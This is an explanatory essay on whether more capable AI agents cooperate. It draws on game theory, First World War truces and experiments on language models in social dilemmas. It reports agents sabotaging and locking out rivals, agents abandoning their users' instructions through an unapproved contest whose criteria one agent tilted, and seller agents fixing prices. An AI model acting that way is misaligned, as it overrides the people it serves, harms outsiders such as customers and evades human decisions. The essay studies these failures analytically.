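# Capability, cooperation and truces among AI agents

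## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, through software tools, messages or moves in a game. Companies now run many agents in the same codebases, markets and chat channels, often for different people and with different instructions, so the agents have to deal with one another. They sometimes duplicate or sabotage each other's work. Much of the research on such groups is about whether these problems will fade as the models improve.

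Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran experiments on groups of Claude agents and concluded, in its post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026), that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". (Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.) The team therefore called for "environments that exert the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on us", and for computing systems redesigned for actors that can copy and improve themselves.

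The team presents the first half of that conclusion as a finding and supports it with experiments in which Claude agents hunted for software flaws, built a computer game, set prices and fought over a server. The second half, the call for social pressure, is a proposal. Social pressure means consequences that other agents attach to an agent's conduct, such as a bad reputation, exclusion or punishment. Anthropic describes no experiment that compares groups with and without such consequences. The closest is the game-building task, in which prompts let some groups form their own teams and gave others fixed roles or a chief executive, with little difference in the results. The prompts changed who gave orders but did not add reputations that agents could lose.

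It is also unclear whether the pressure should act on the model or on its surroundings. Evolution changed what humans are disposed to do, which for a model corresponds to training. Markets, courts and reputations work on people as they already are. They change what people benefit from telling others, although, as the team notes, they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. A designer who copies these institutions changes what agents can see, say, remember, gain and lose, without changing the model. Training and institution-building need separate tests, since either could work where the other fails.

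### Three readings of the claim

"Doesn't naturally emerge" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another. In each, capability means how well a model does tasks on its own. Researchers gauge this by test scores, model generation, or whether the model reasons at length before it answers.

The mildest reading is that capability is not sufficient for cooperation. One clear case of capable agents that could have helped each other but did not is enough to establish it. Refuting it would require showing that agents above some level of capability cooperate in every kind of setting, even when their interests conflict and no rule or institution pushes them to. No finite set of experiments can show that, though many cases of cooperation in unfamiliar settings would make the reading hard to defend. Theory also favours it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024)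 models several people who each delegate decisions to an AI system, separates the systems' capabilities from their alignment, and shows that good outcomes require both. The reading is probably true but not very informative, because more capable models could still cooperate far more often than weak ones.

A bolder reading is that capability does not predict cooperation at all. Anthropic leans towards this view when it writes of an "orthogonality between prosociality and other capabilities", meaning that they vary independently. A steady trend in either direction, across several developers' models and several kinds of task, would count against it, and some such trends already exist. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured how much of their solo success eleven models from seven providers lost when they had to coordinate. The weakest models lost roughly half, and more capable models lost less,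 though even the best lost some. The three weakest came from three different model families, so one developer's habits cannot explain the pattern. Anthropic's evidence for independence is narrower. It comes from a conflict among three Claude agents with incompatible instructions, in which its strongest models often locked their rivals out before making peace, even though 98 per cent of the runs with one of them, Claude Mythos 5, ended in a truce.

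The most alarming reading is that capability reduces cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in games that set private gain against the common good. This reading would be wrong if more capable models cooperated at least as often as weaker ones in the same games with the same payoffs. *CoopEval*'s own baseline cannot settle the question, because all six of the recent models it tested defected throughout when they played such games once and without added rules, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length, which left no room for a decline. The conditions also matter, since the same models cooperated much more under certain cooperation mechanisms, which are rules that make cooperation the better choice for a self-interested agent.

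### Cooperation, coordination and competence

Suppose four flatmates invite friends to dinner. If the one who promised a curry cannot cook, the meal fails for lack of competence. If all four cook well but three of them make dessert, they have failed to coordinate, because their actions did not fit together even though everyone was willing. If they have agreed on a menu and can all cook it, but each leaves the tedious shopping to the others, they have failed to cooperate. Cooperation means acting so that the group does better, even when the actor gains nothing or loses something by it.

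Anthropic's team uses "coordination" broadly, for agents whose code changes collide and also for agents that attack each other, so its claim covers failures that may need quite different remedies. Similarly, a shared dinner can fail because nobody can cook or because nobody did the shopping. Cooking lessons would help with the first problem but not the second, which might need a rota with a penalty for shirkers.

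Researchers can check for competence by giving the whole task to one agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and each agent held facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. The agents could evidently weigh the evidence once they had it, but the groups fell short in bringing out what each member knew and getting the others to trust it.

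The check is useful but imperfect, since a lone agent doesn't have to communicate, which is a skill in itself. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings around everyday tasks, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some of that gap may come from agents putting their own user first, and some may just come from the difficulty of communicating.

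### Three games

Game theory gives these situations an exact form. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing. The table lists one player's payoffs.

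| Game and choice | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: hunt the stag | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: hunt a hare | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two players who follow their own interest end with 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. Players need to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting earns more, and on this standard analysis greater intelligence does not remove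 the problem. When the game repeats, it also matters that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers it does, because cooperating earns 3 a round and taking turns averages 2.5.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. It can still be bad for every player. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they cooperated, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5.

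If neither player randomizes, the stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. A player gains nothing by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the partner will do. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt the stag with probability *p* expects 2*p* from the stag and 1 from a hare, and so should hunt the stag only if *p* is above one half. A believable message or a record of past hunts can be enough to move both hunters to the better equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, however, a promise does not change the incentive to defect.

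The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. In an example from *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, four players can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who gave it. If each player starts with one dollar and all contribute, the pot grows to eight dollars and each player receives two. If one player holds back, the pot grows to six dollars and each share is $1.50, so the free rider finishes with $2.50 and the contributors with $1.50. If nobody contributes, each player keeps the original dollar. The same dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is greater than one and less than the number of players.

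Economists and psychologists call the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game social dilemmas because each player gains by not cooperating, but all lose if none cooperates. The stag hunt lacks that temptation, since a player does best by hunting stag if its partner does too. A model that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma may be following its payoffs, but one that hunts hare when its partner would have hunted stag has missed a gain for itself as well as its partner.

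### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with different but partly overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, typically secret and harmful to someone outside the group, as when rival sellers fix a price. The paper treats plain incompetence separately from these three categories.

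One experiment shows how agents can miscoordinate even when each follows a sensible rule. Researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

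The categories matter for the claim because capability may reduce some problems and worsen others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want. They also see possible benefits for conflict, since capable systems could search for settlements, monitor agreements or mediate. A study that averaged over all these cases could find no effect of capability because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

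Anthropic's remark about individual alignment applies most plainly to conflict. Two agents that each serve a different person faithfully can still clash if those people want different things. Anderson argues more broadly, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a group of agents does not necessarily inherit the safe properties of its members. He also sees a trade-off in training. Teaching agents to defer to one another may help them share work but also make collusion easier, while teaching them to resist exploitation may make them more stubborn in a dispute.

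### Truces and the users behind the agents

A truce is an agreement by all parties to stop acting against one another, either by standing down or by accepting a procedure that settles the dispute. If fighting works like mutual defection, a truce raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3. The payoffs to those the agents work for may differ.

In several of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 agents whose users wanted the same program in different programming languages agreed to hold a speed contest and let the winner keep the codebase. The losers conceded gracefully, which meant abandoning their users' instructions. No user had approved the contest, and its terms may not have been fair, because one agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language. In other runs, agents removed their sabotage, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. Both outcomes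 count as truces, but only the second returned the decision to the people entitled to make it.

A truce can also harm people outside it. When the team placed competing sellers in a simulated market and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was a truce between the sellers, but it would have acted as a cartel against any customers. Anyone reporting a high rate of truces should therefore also report how often the users got what they asked for, or at least had a say in giving it up.

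### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what self-interested players would do under exact assumptions, but not whether language models meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments isolate single causes in settings much simpler than a workplace. Long simulations are closer to real groups, but they usually have fewer runs and many causes acting at once. Incidents happen under real conditions but have no comparison group. Testing the proposal about social pressure requires experiments that change the environment while keeping the model fixed, and studies that train models among other agents.

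## What game theory predicts about ability and truces

Two self-interested players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma will both defect, however intelligent they are. Ability matters when they expect to meet again, because each can then weigh the gain from defecting now against what it would lose later. A player that looks further ahead may therefore cooperate, but it may also foresee the end of the game, which gives it a reason to defect, or find a way to defect unnoticed.

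### When repetition makes cooperation pay

In the earlier game, a lone defector gets 5, players who both cooperate get 3 each, and players who both defect get 1 each. After each round, the players meet again with probability *d*. Both use a strategy called GRIM, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good.

A player that always cooperates can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A player that defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if

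3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At *d* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At *d* = 0.2, defecting is better because it is worth 5.25, while cooperating is worth 3.75.

When the other player is more forgiving, the game must be expected to last longer for cooperation to hold. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Defecting brings no net gain only if 3*d* is at least 2, so the threshold for *d* rises to two thirds.

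Both thresholds assume that players notice every defection. If a GRIM player notices each defection only with probability *q*, a defector collects 5 a round until its partner notices, and the same comparison gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *q*). The chance of another round must then be at least two thirds if the partner notices half of all defections, and at least 0.8 if it notices a quarter of them. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when agents are good at monitoring one another and harder when they are good at hiding what they do.

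### A known last round

The calculation changes if the players know when the game will end. If it lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because there are no later rounds in which defection could be punished. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will affect the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow it earn 10 each, while two who never thought of it could earn 30 each by cooperating throughout. To prevent this, Tewolde and colleagues flip a biased coin after each round of their repeated games to decide whether play continues.

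Foresight harms cooperation most when both players have it. If only one agent anticipates the end of a ten-round game and its partner plays GRIM throughout, that agent does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. It earns 32 and its partner earns 27.

A well-known computer tournament shows how cooperation can depend on nobody exploiting the last rounds of a game. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited social scientists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat did best among the 63 entries. He then simulated evolution by letting successful programs multiply. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of Axelrod's later book of the same name, Binmore explains that Axelrod had inadvertently run this simulation with a fixed number of rounds. In every equilibrium of such a game, both players defect in every round. Cooperation survived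 because none of the 63 programs took advantage of the last rounds, and cleverer entries might have destroyed it.

### Which equilibrium to play

If *d* is above 0.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in a single game. Infinitely many other equilibria lie between these extremes. Game theorists described them in the early 1950s in a result called the folk theorem. An agent could calculate all of them and still not know which one its partner is following.

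Two strategies that each cooperate with their own copies can fail to cooperate with each other. TAT-FOR-TIT defects until its opponent defects, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two copies of it defect once and cooperate from then on, and two GRIM players cooperate from the start. But when the two strategies meet, GRIM responds to TAT-FOR-TIT's opening defection by defecting for good, so they never cooperate in the same round. Even capable players can fail this way if their conventions differ. More computing power would help only if it let one of them recognise the other's convention before the first move.

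Evolution can select an equilibrium, but which one it selects depends on the starting mix of programs. Binmore reports that in simulations by the economist Bruce Linster, tit-for-tat was the most common survivor from only about a quarter of the possible starting mixtures of Axelrod's programs. When Linster began with all 26 of the simplest programs, GRIM usually ended up with more than half of the population. In much longer simulations by another researcher, programs that open by defecting eventually won. These results give little reason to expect a population of agents to become more forgiving without help.

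Onlookers can narrow the choice. Binmore describes a society of three in which two players meet each round while the third watches, and whoever next meets a player that cheated punishes it. A newcomer has to behave well from its first move, even towards a stranger, because the onlooker may be its next partner. This simple form of social pressure requires only that agents can see how others behave and will act on what they see.

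### Why costly fights happen at all

Agents in conflict often disagree over how to divide something, such as control of a server, and could in principle settle without a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to do this. War harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result of fighting and avoids the harm.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. A fight is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B will let A have any share up to *p* + *b*. Any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both sides than fighting. If *p* = 0.6 and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, A should accept anything above 0.5 and B should concede anything below 0.7. The range is *a* + *b* wide, so there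 is little room for compromise when fighting reduces payoffs only slightly.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational sides might still fail to reach a deal within this range. One is private information. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it will demand at least 0.7, but if B puts A's chance at 0.5, it will concede at most 0.6. They could compare what they know, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of the quality of its forces just by announcing it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

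Greater ability helps with part of this problem. Fearon follows the standard assumption that fully rational players with the same information reach the same estimate. On this assumption, if they disagree only because the world is complicated, at least one of them has reasoned badly. More capable agents should make that mistake less often, but they would still have secrets and reasons to bluff, and they might bluff more convincingly.

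Another reason is that the sides cannot commit to a deal, which is a more serious problem when one of them is growing stronger. Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake in every round, and the chance of another round is always 0.9. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, which is worth 10 on average. Each side loses 1 in a war, whoever wins. B would win a war now with probability 0.6, but from the next round on its chance will be only 0.2. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B. If B waits, A can give it all of this round's prize, worth 1, but from the next round on A needs to leave B only what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B, so B attacks. A would do better to promise B a little over half of the prize in every round, but once A was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. An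 agent whose rival is about to receive a better model or more computing power would be in B's position.

The last reason is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, because rivals can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate building contracts among families. Powell (2006) treats indivisible prizes as commitment problems. A lottery divides the chances of winning, but it keeps the peace only if the loser accepts the result. The Claude agents used a speed contest in a similar way to settle who got an indivisible prize, and the truce held because the losers stood down.

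These reasons explain how a fight can happen, but they don't predict when one will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly chance. A few runs with language models would therefore be weak evidence of how likely a truce is.

### The advantage of striking first

So far A's chance of winning has not depended on who attacks. Now suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. Fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from attacking and will not settle for less. B can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from attacking, so it will concede at most 0.5 to A, and no peaceful division satisfies both. The table compares this with cases in which striking first matters less.

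| Advantage of striking first | A wins if A strikes first | A wins if B strikes first | A needs at least | B concedes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Peace cannot be sustained when the difference between A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if B attacks first exceeds the combined costs of fighting. In the last row, the difference is 0.4 and the costs are 0.2. Both sides would still prefer some divisions of the prize to an open fight in which neither has the advantage of attacking first. If A's chance of winning such a fight is 0.6, fighting would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3 after costs, so both would prefer a deal that gives A 0.6 of the prize and B 0.4. But A could get 0.7 by attacking first, and B could get 0.5 by doing the same, so neither can trust the other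 to keep the deal.

Repetition may not help either. Fearon compares the sides to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A threat to retaliate in the next round is not credible if the victim won't survive to carry it out. Talking works better in a stag hunt, a milder situation where each side would attack only if it expected the other to. Fearon thinks communication should resolve this easily.

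Faster agents can make truces harder because a rival has less time to respond to a first move. More forceful agents can do the same if their first move disables the rival, for instance by removing its access to a server. But Fearon points out that weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, without rewarding whoever attacks first, can widen the bargaining range because they make war riskier for both sides.

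A designer can therefore reduce the advantage of moving first without making the agents less powerful. A server might restore any access that one agent takes from another, or delay changes to access until both have replied. In the example, this would narrow the gap between A's chances of winning when it moves first and when it moves second, and reopen the range of deals both would accept. Raising the costs of fighting would also work once the combined costs exceeded 0.4.

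Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other obstacles to peace harder to overcome. His judgement rests on the history of states, which take time to mobilise and usually survive a first strike. A software agent might lock out a rival in a single step, so first-strike advantages could rule out peace more often among agents.

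### Truces in the trenches

The Western Front in the First World War shows how enemies can stop fighting without a treaty. *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, a chapter from Axelrod's 1984 book, describes how soldiers on both sides held their fire or aimed to miss, against their commanders' wishes. It draws on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and reminiscences from almost all of the 57 British divisions.

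Axelrod treats the front as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between small units. Shooting weakened an enemy who might attack later, but both units did better if neither shot. He argues that restraint was possible because the same units faced each other in the same place for long periods. Quiet spells often began by accident, such as when both sides fetched their rations at the same hour after dark, or when heavy rain stopped the fighting and the calm outlasted the rain. Commanders easily suppressed truces that soldiers arranged by shouting across the lines, so the truces that lasted depended on habits that each side could observe.

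Soldiers also showed that they could hit back. German snipers fired at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and units often answered a breach of the truce with two or three times the force. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and those leaving explained the local understanding to those arriving. In some sectors the artillery fired at the same target at the same time each day, which looked aggressive to headquarters but was predictable, so the enemy knew when to keep clear.

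These conditions were very different from those of the gunslingers. One volley could not eliminate the opposing unit, and replacements made up its losses, so it could always retaliate. The system collapsed when headquarters ordered regular raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could not fake a raid because commanders could verify it by its prisoners or casualties. Each raid also invited another in revenge. The truces had depended partly on the soldiers' freedom to ignore the people they were fighting for. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes fraternisation as a form of disobedience, and an employer might also consider agents disobedient if they make peace by dropping their instructions.

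Much of the criticism of Axelrod comes from other social scientists and philosophers, who often reinterpret the same evidence. Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire made them immediately safer. Writing for the politics site Good Authority, he says that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get men to shoot, though he claims no special knowledge of the war. Joanne Gowa's review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images (1986)*, quotes Ashworth himself saying that less aggression meant a better chance of survival. Axelrod would presumably reply that a weakened enemy was less dangerous in the next big battle. If Gelman and Gowa are right, the truces did not depend on the soldiers expecting to face each other for a long time, and the lesson for a designer would be to make attacking immediately unrewarding.

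Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, object that the theory leaves too much out. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time, and mostly between non-elite units. Breaches were common, although two players using tit-for-tat should never breach. Elite units also had different attitudes and incentives, so their record does not show that skill itself made truces less likely. But long contact and the ability to retaliate were plainly not enough by themselves. More broadly, Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, finds practically no successful applications of such simulations to real events.

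Historians also suggest that truces were more common than Axelrod thought. He wanted to explain why they were typical of this war but of few others, whereas Jones, in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*, writes that soldiers have always arranged truces when it suited them. Axelrod also held that open truces became rare after commanders cracked down, but the historian Thomas Weber has found evidence that Christmas truces continued throughout the war, according to the University of Aberdeen's *New evidence of First World War Christmas truces uncovered*. These points don't undermine the role of retaliation or long contact, but they suggest that truces can arise in more varied conditions than Axelrod's account implies.

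### What the models leave out about language models

Game theory assumes that players have settled preferences, but a language model's apparent preferences can change with a sentence in its prompt. Tewolde and colleagues cite studies that tried to make models more cooperative by giving them a prosocial persona, encouraging long-term thinking or training them further. They also cite a finding that earlier models were more forgiving than humans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the payoffs alone would not predict. In their own experiments, the newer models usually gave self-interest and equilibrium play as at least part of their reasoning, which is closer to the theory. However, those games had explicit payoffs, and an agent at work rarely sees its payoffs written down.

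Fearon also deliberately sets aside leaders who start wars in which other people suffer the losses. Agents may resemble these leaders, because their users bear the lost work and wasted computing. If agents give those losses no weight, *a* and *b* fall to zero. With *p* = 0.6, the bargaining range then shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to the single point 0.6, and any advantage from striking first removes that point too.

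These game-theoretic models assume that players choose independently and remember what happened. Two copies of one language model with the same prompt may well make the same choice because they reason alike. Some theorists have argued that such similarity makes cooperation rational even in a single prisoner's dilemma, but Binmore dismisses this argument as a fallacy. Either way, a language model may behave differently against its own copies than against a stranger. An agent that starts each session without a record of the last one also cannot carry out GRIM's threat, however long the relationship lasts.

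Finally, these games fix the list of possible moves in advance, but an agent that can write software may invent new ones. It may find a new way to disable a rival, which would increase the gain from attacking, or build a shared log that exposes broken promises, which would make agreements easier to enforce. The effect of greater capability therefore depends partly on how agents use it.

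## Games that set self-interest against the group

Researchers can put the payoffs of these games in a prompt, have language models play, and count how often the models cooperate. These experiments cost little enough that researchers can compare many models over hundreds of rounds. But a low count is ambiguous, because the model may have missed the benefits of cooperating or may have correctly chosen what its payoffs favored.

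### Reasoning before a single choice

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that more capable models cooperate less. Both counted models built to reason at length before answering as more capable. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have since surpassed, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, on a single round of the four-player public goods game described earlier. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to work through the choice in 15 steps, it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have changed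 the model's goal as well as the length of its reasoning.

They also compared models from four developers with and without reasoning, again with 100 trials for each model and game. The table gives the number of trials in which each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
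| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it tests one model with reasoning on and off, and it found only a small drop in cooperation. The large drops came from comparing models that also differ in training. Which developer made the model mattered at least as much as whether it used reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected without reasoning, while Claude almost always cooperated even with reasoning on.

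Judged by self-interest alone, o1 also played these single-round games well. Li and Shirado then tested groups of four over ten rounds, with 100 groups for each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less in response. In evenly split groups, cooperation settled below one half.

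The o1 model also punished others less often than GPT-4o did. When a bystander could give up some of its own money to punish a player who had not cooperated, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. This matters for the call for social pressure, which works only if some agents apply it. However, the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often in this game than the non-reasoning versions.

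### Choosing whether to live with punishment

In the other experiment, described in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose one of two groups. Members of one group could reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions, and members of the other could not.

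Each agent then received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Each agent also received 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. If nobody spent any of these, each agent finished the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one. A punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from its target, so it destroyed four tokens.

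The researchers ran most models five times. The table counts a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Share of free-riding choices | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
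| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four models at the top do not reason at length, and each contributed more on average than any reasoning model. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. One of its agents wrote that free-riding was the best strategy in the group without punishment, because nothing there enforced cooperation. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about half of its tokens whatever the others did. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely remained when the researchers varied the payoffs and the wording.

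However, o3-mini agents contributed more at higher reasoning effort. Their earnings fell as effort increased, and at high effort they earned less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains part of the drop in earnings, because the ratio of punishments to rewards rose with effort. A single run at high effort is not enough to establish a trend, but the result does not fit the idea that more reasoning always makes a model contribute less.

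The results also show a weakness of voluntary social pressure. The o1-mini agents joined the group that allowed punishment in only 28 per cent of their choices, so the agents that most needed discipline largely avoided it. Joining did not ensure high contributions either, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined and still gave only about half. Reputation played no part, because the researchers relabelled the agents in every round and an agent could not recognise a free rider it had punished earlier.

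### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger comparison that includes models up to early 2026. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. One version of the prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from the earlier example, and the models knew the game would last ten rounds.

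The models performed similarly in games of competition and coordination, with coordination scores ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's provider explains more of this variation than its size, reasoning or generation.

The conclusion about reasoning has fairly good support. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with extended thinking (39.3 per cent) as without it (39.8 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell only from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than V3. However, models without a thinking mode also wrote out reasons while deciding, which may have narrowed the gap.

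The conclusion about size is weaker. Affonso supports it with averages and ranges for each provider but does not test provider against size. A simple calculation from the published cooperation rates gives a different result. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, provider accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in cooperation, while the split between the nine models Affonso classes as frontier and the eleven smaller ones accounts for about 38 per cent. The frontier models cooperated 55 per cent of the time on average, and the smaller ones 28 per cent.

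Much of this gap between frontier and smaller models could come from differences in their partners rather than in their capability. Frontier models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and program. Smaller models also played one another, usually five times per combination. Most models responded strongly to their partner's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in under 5 per cent after its partner had defected.

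Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent for version 2.0 to 57 per cent for version 3. Each company's larger models did not always show the same trend as its smaller ones. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, not far below GPT-4.1 at 54 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

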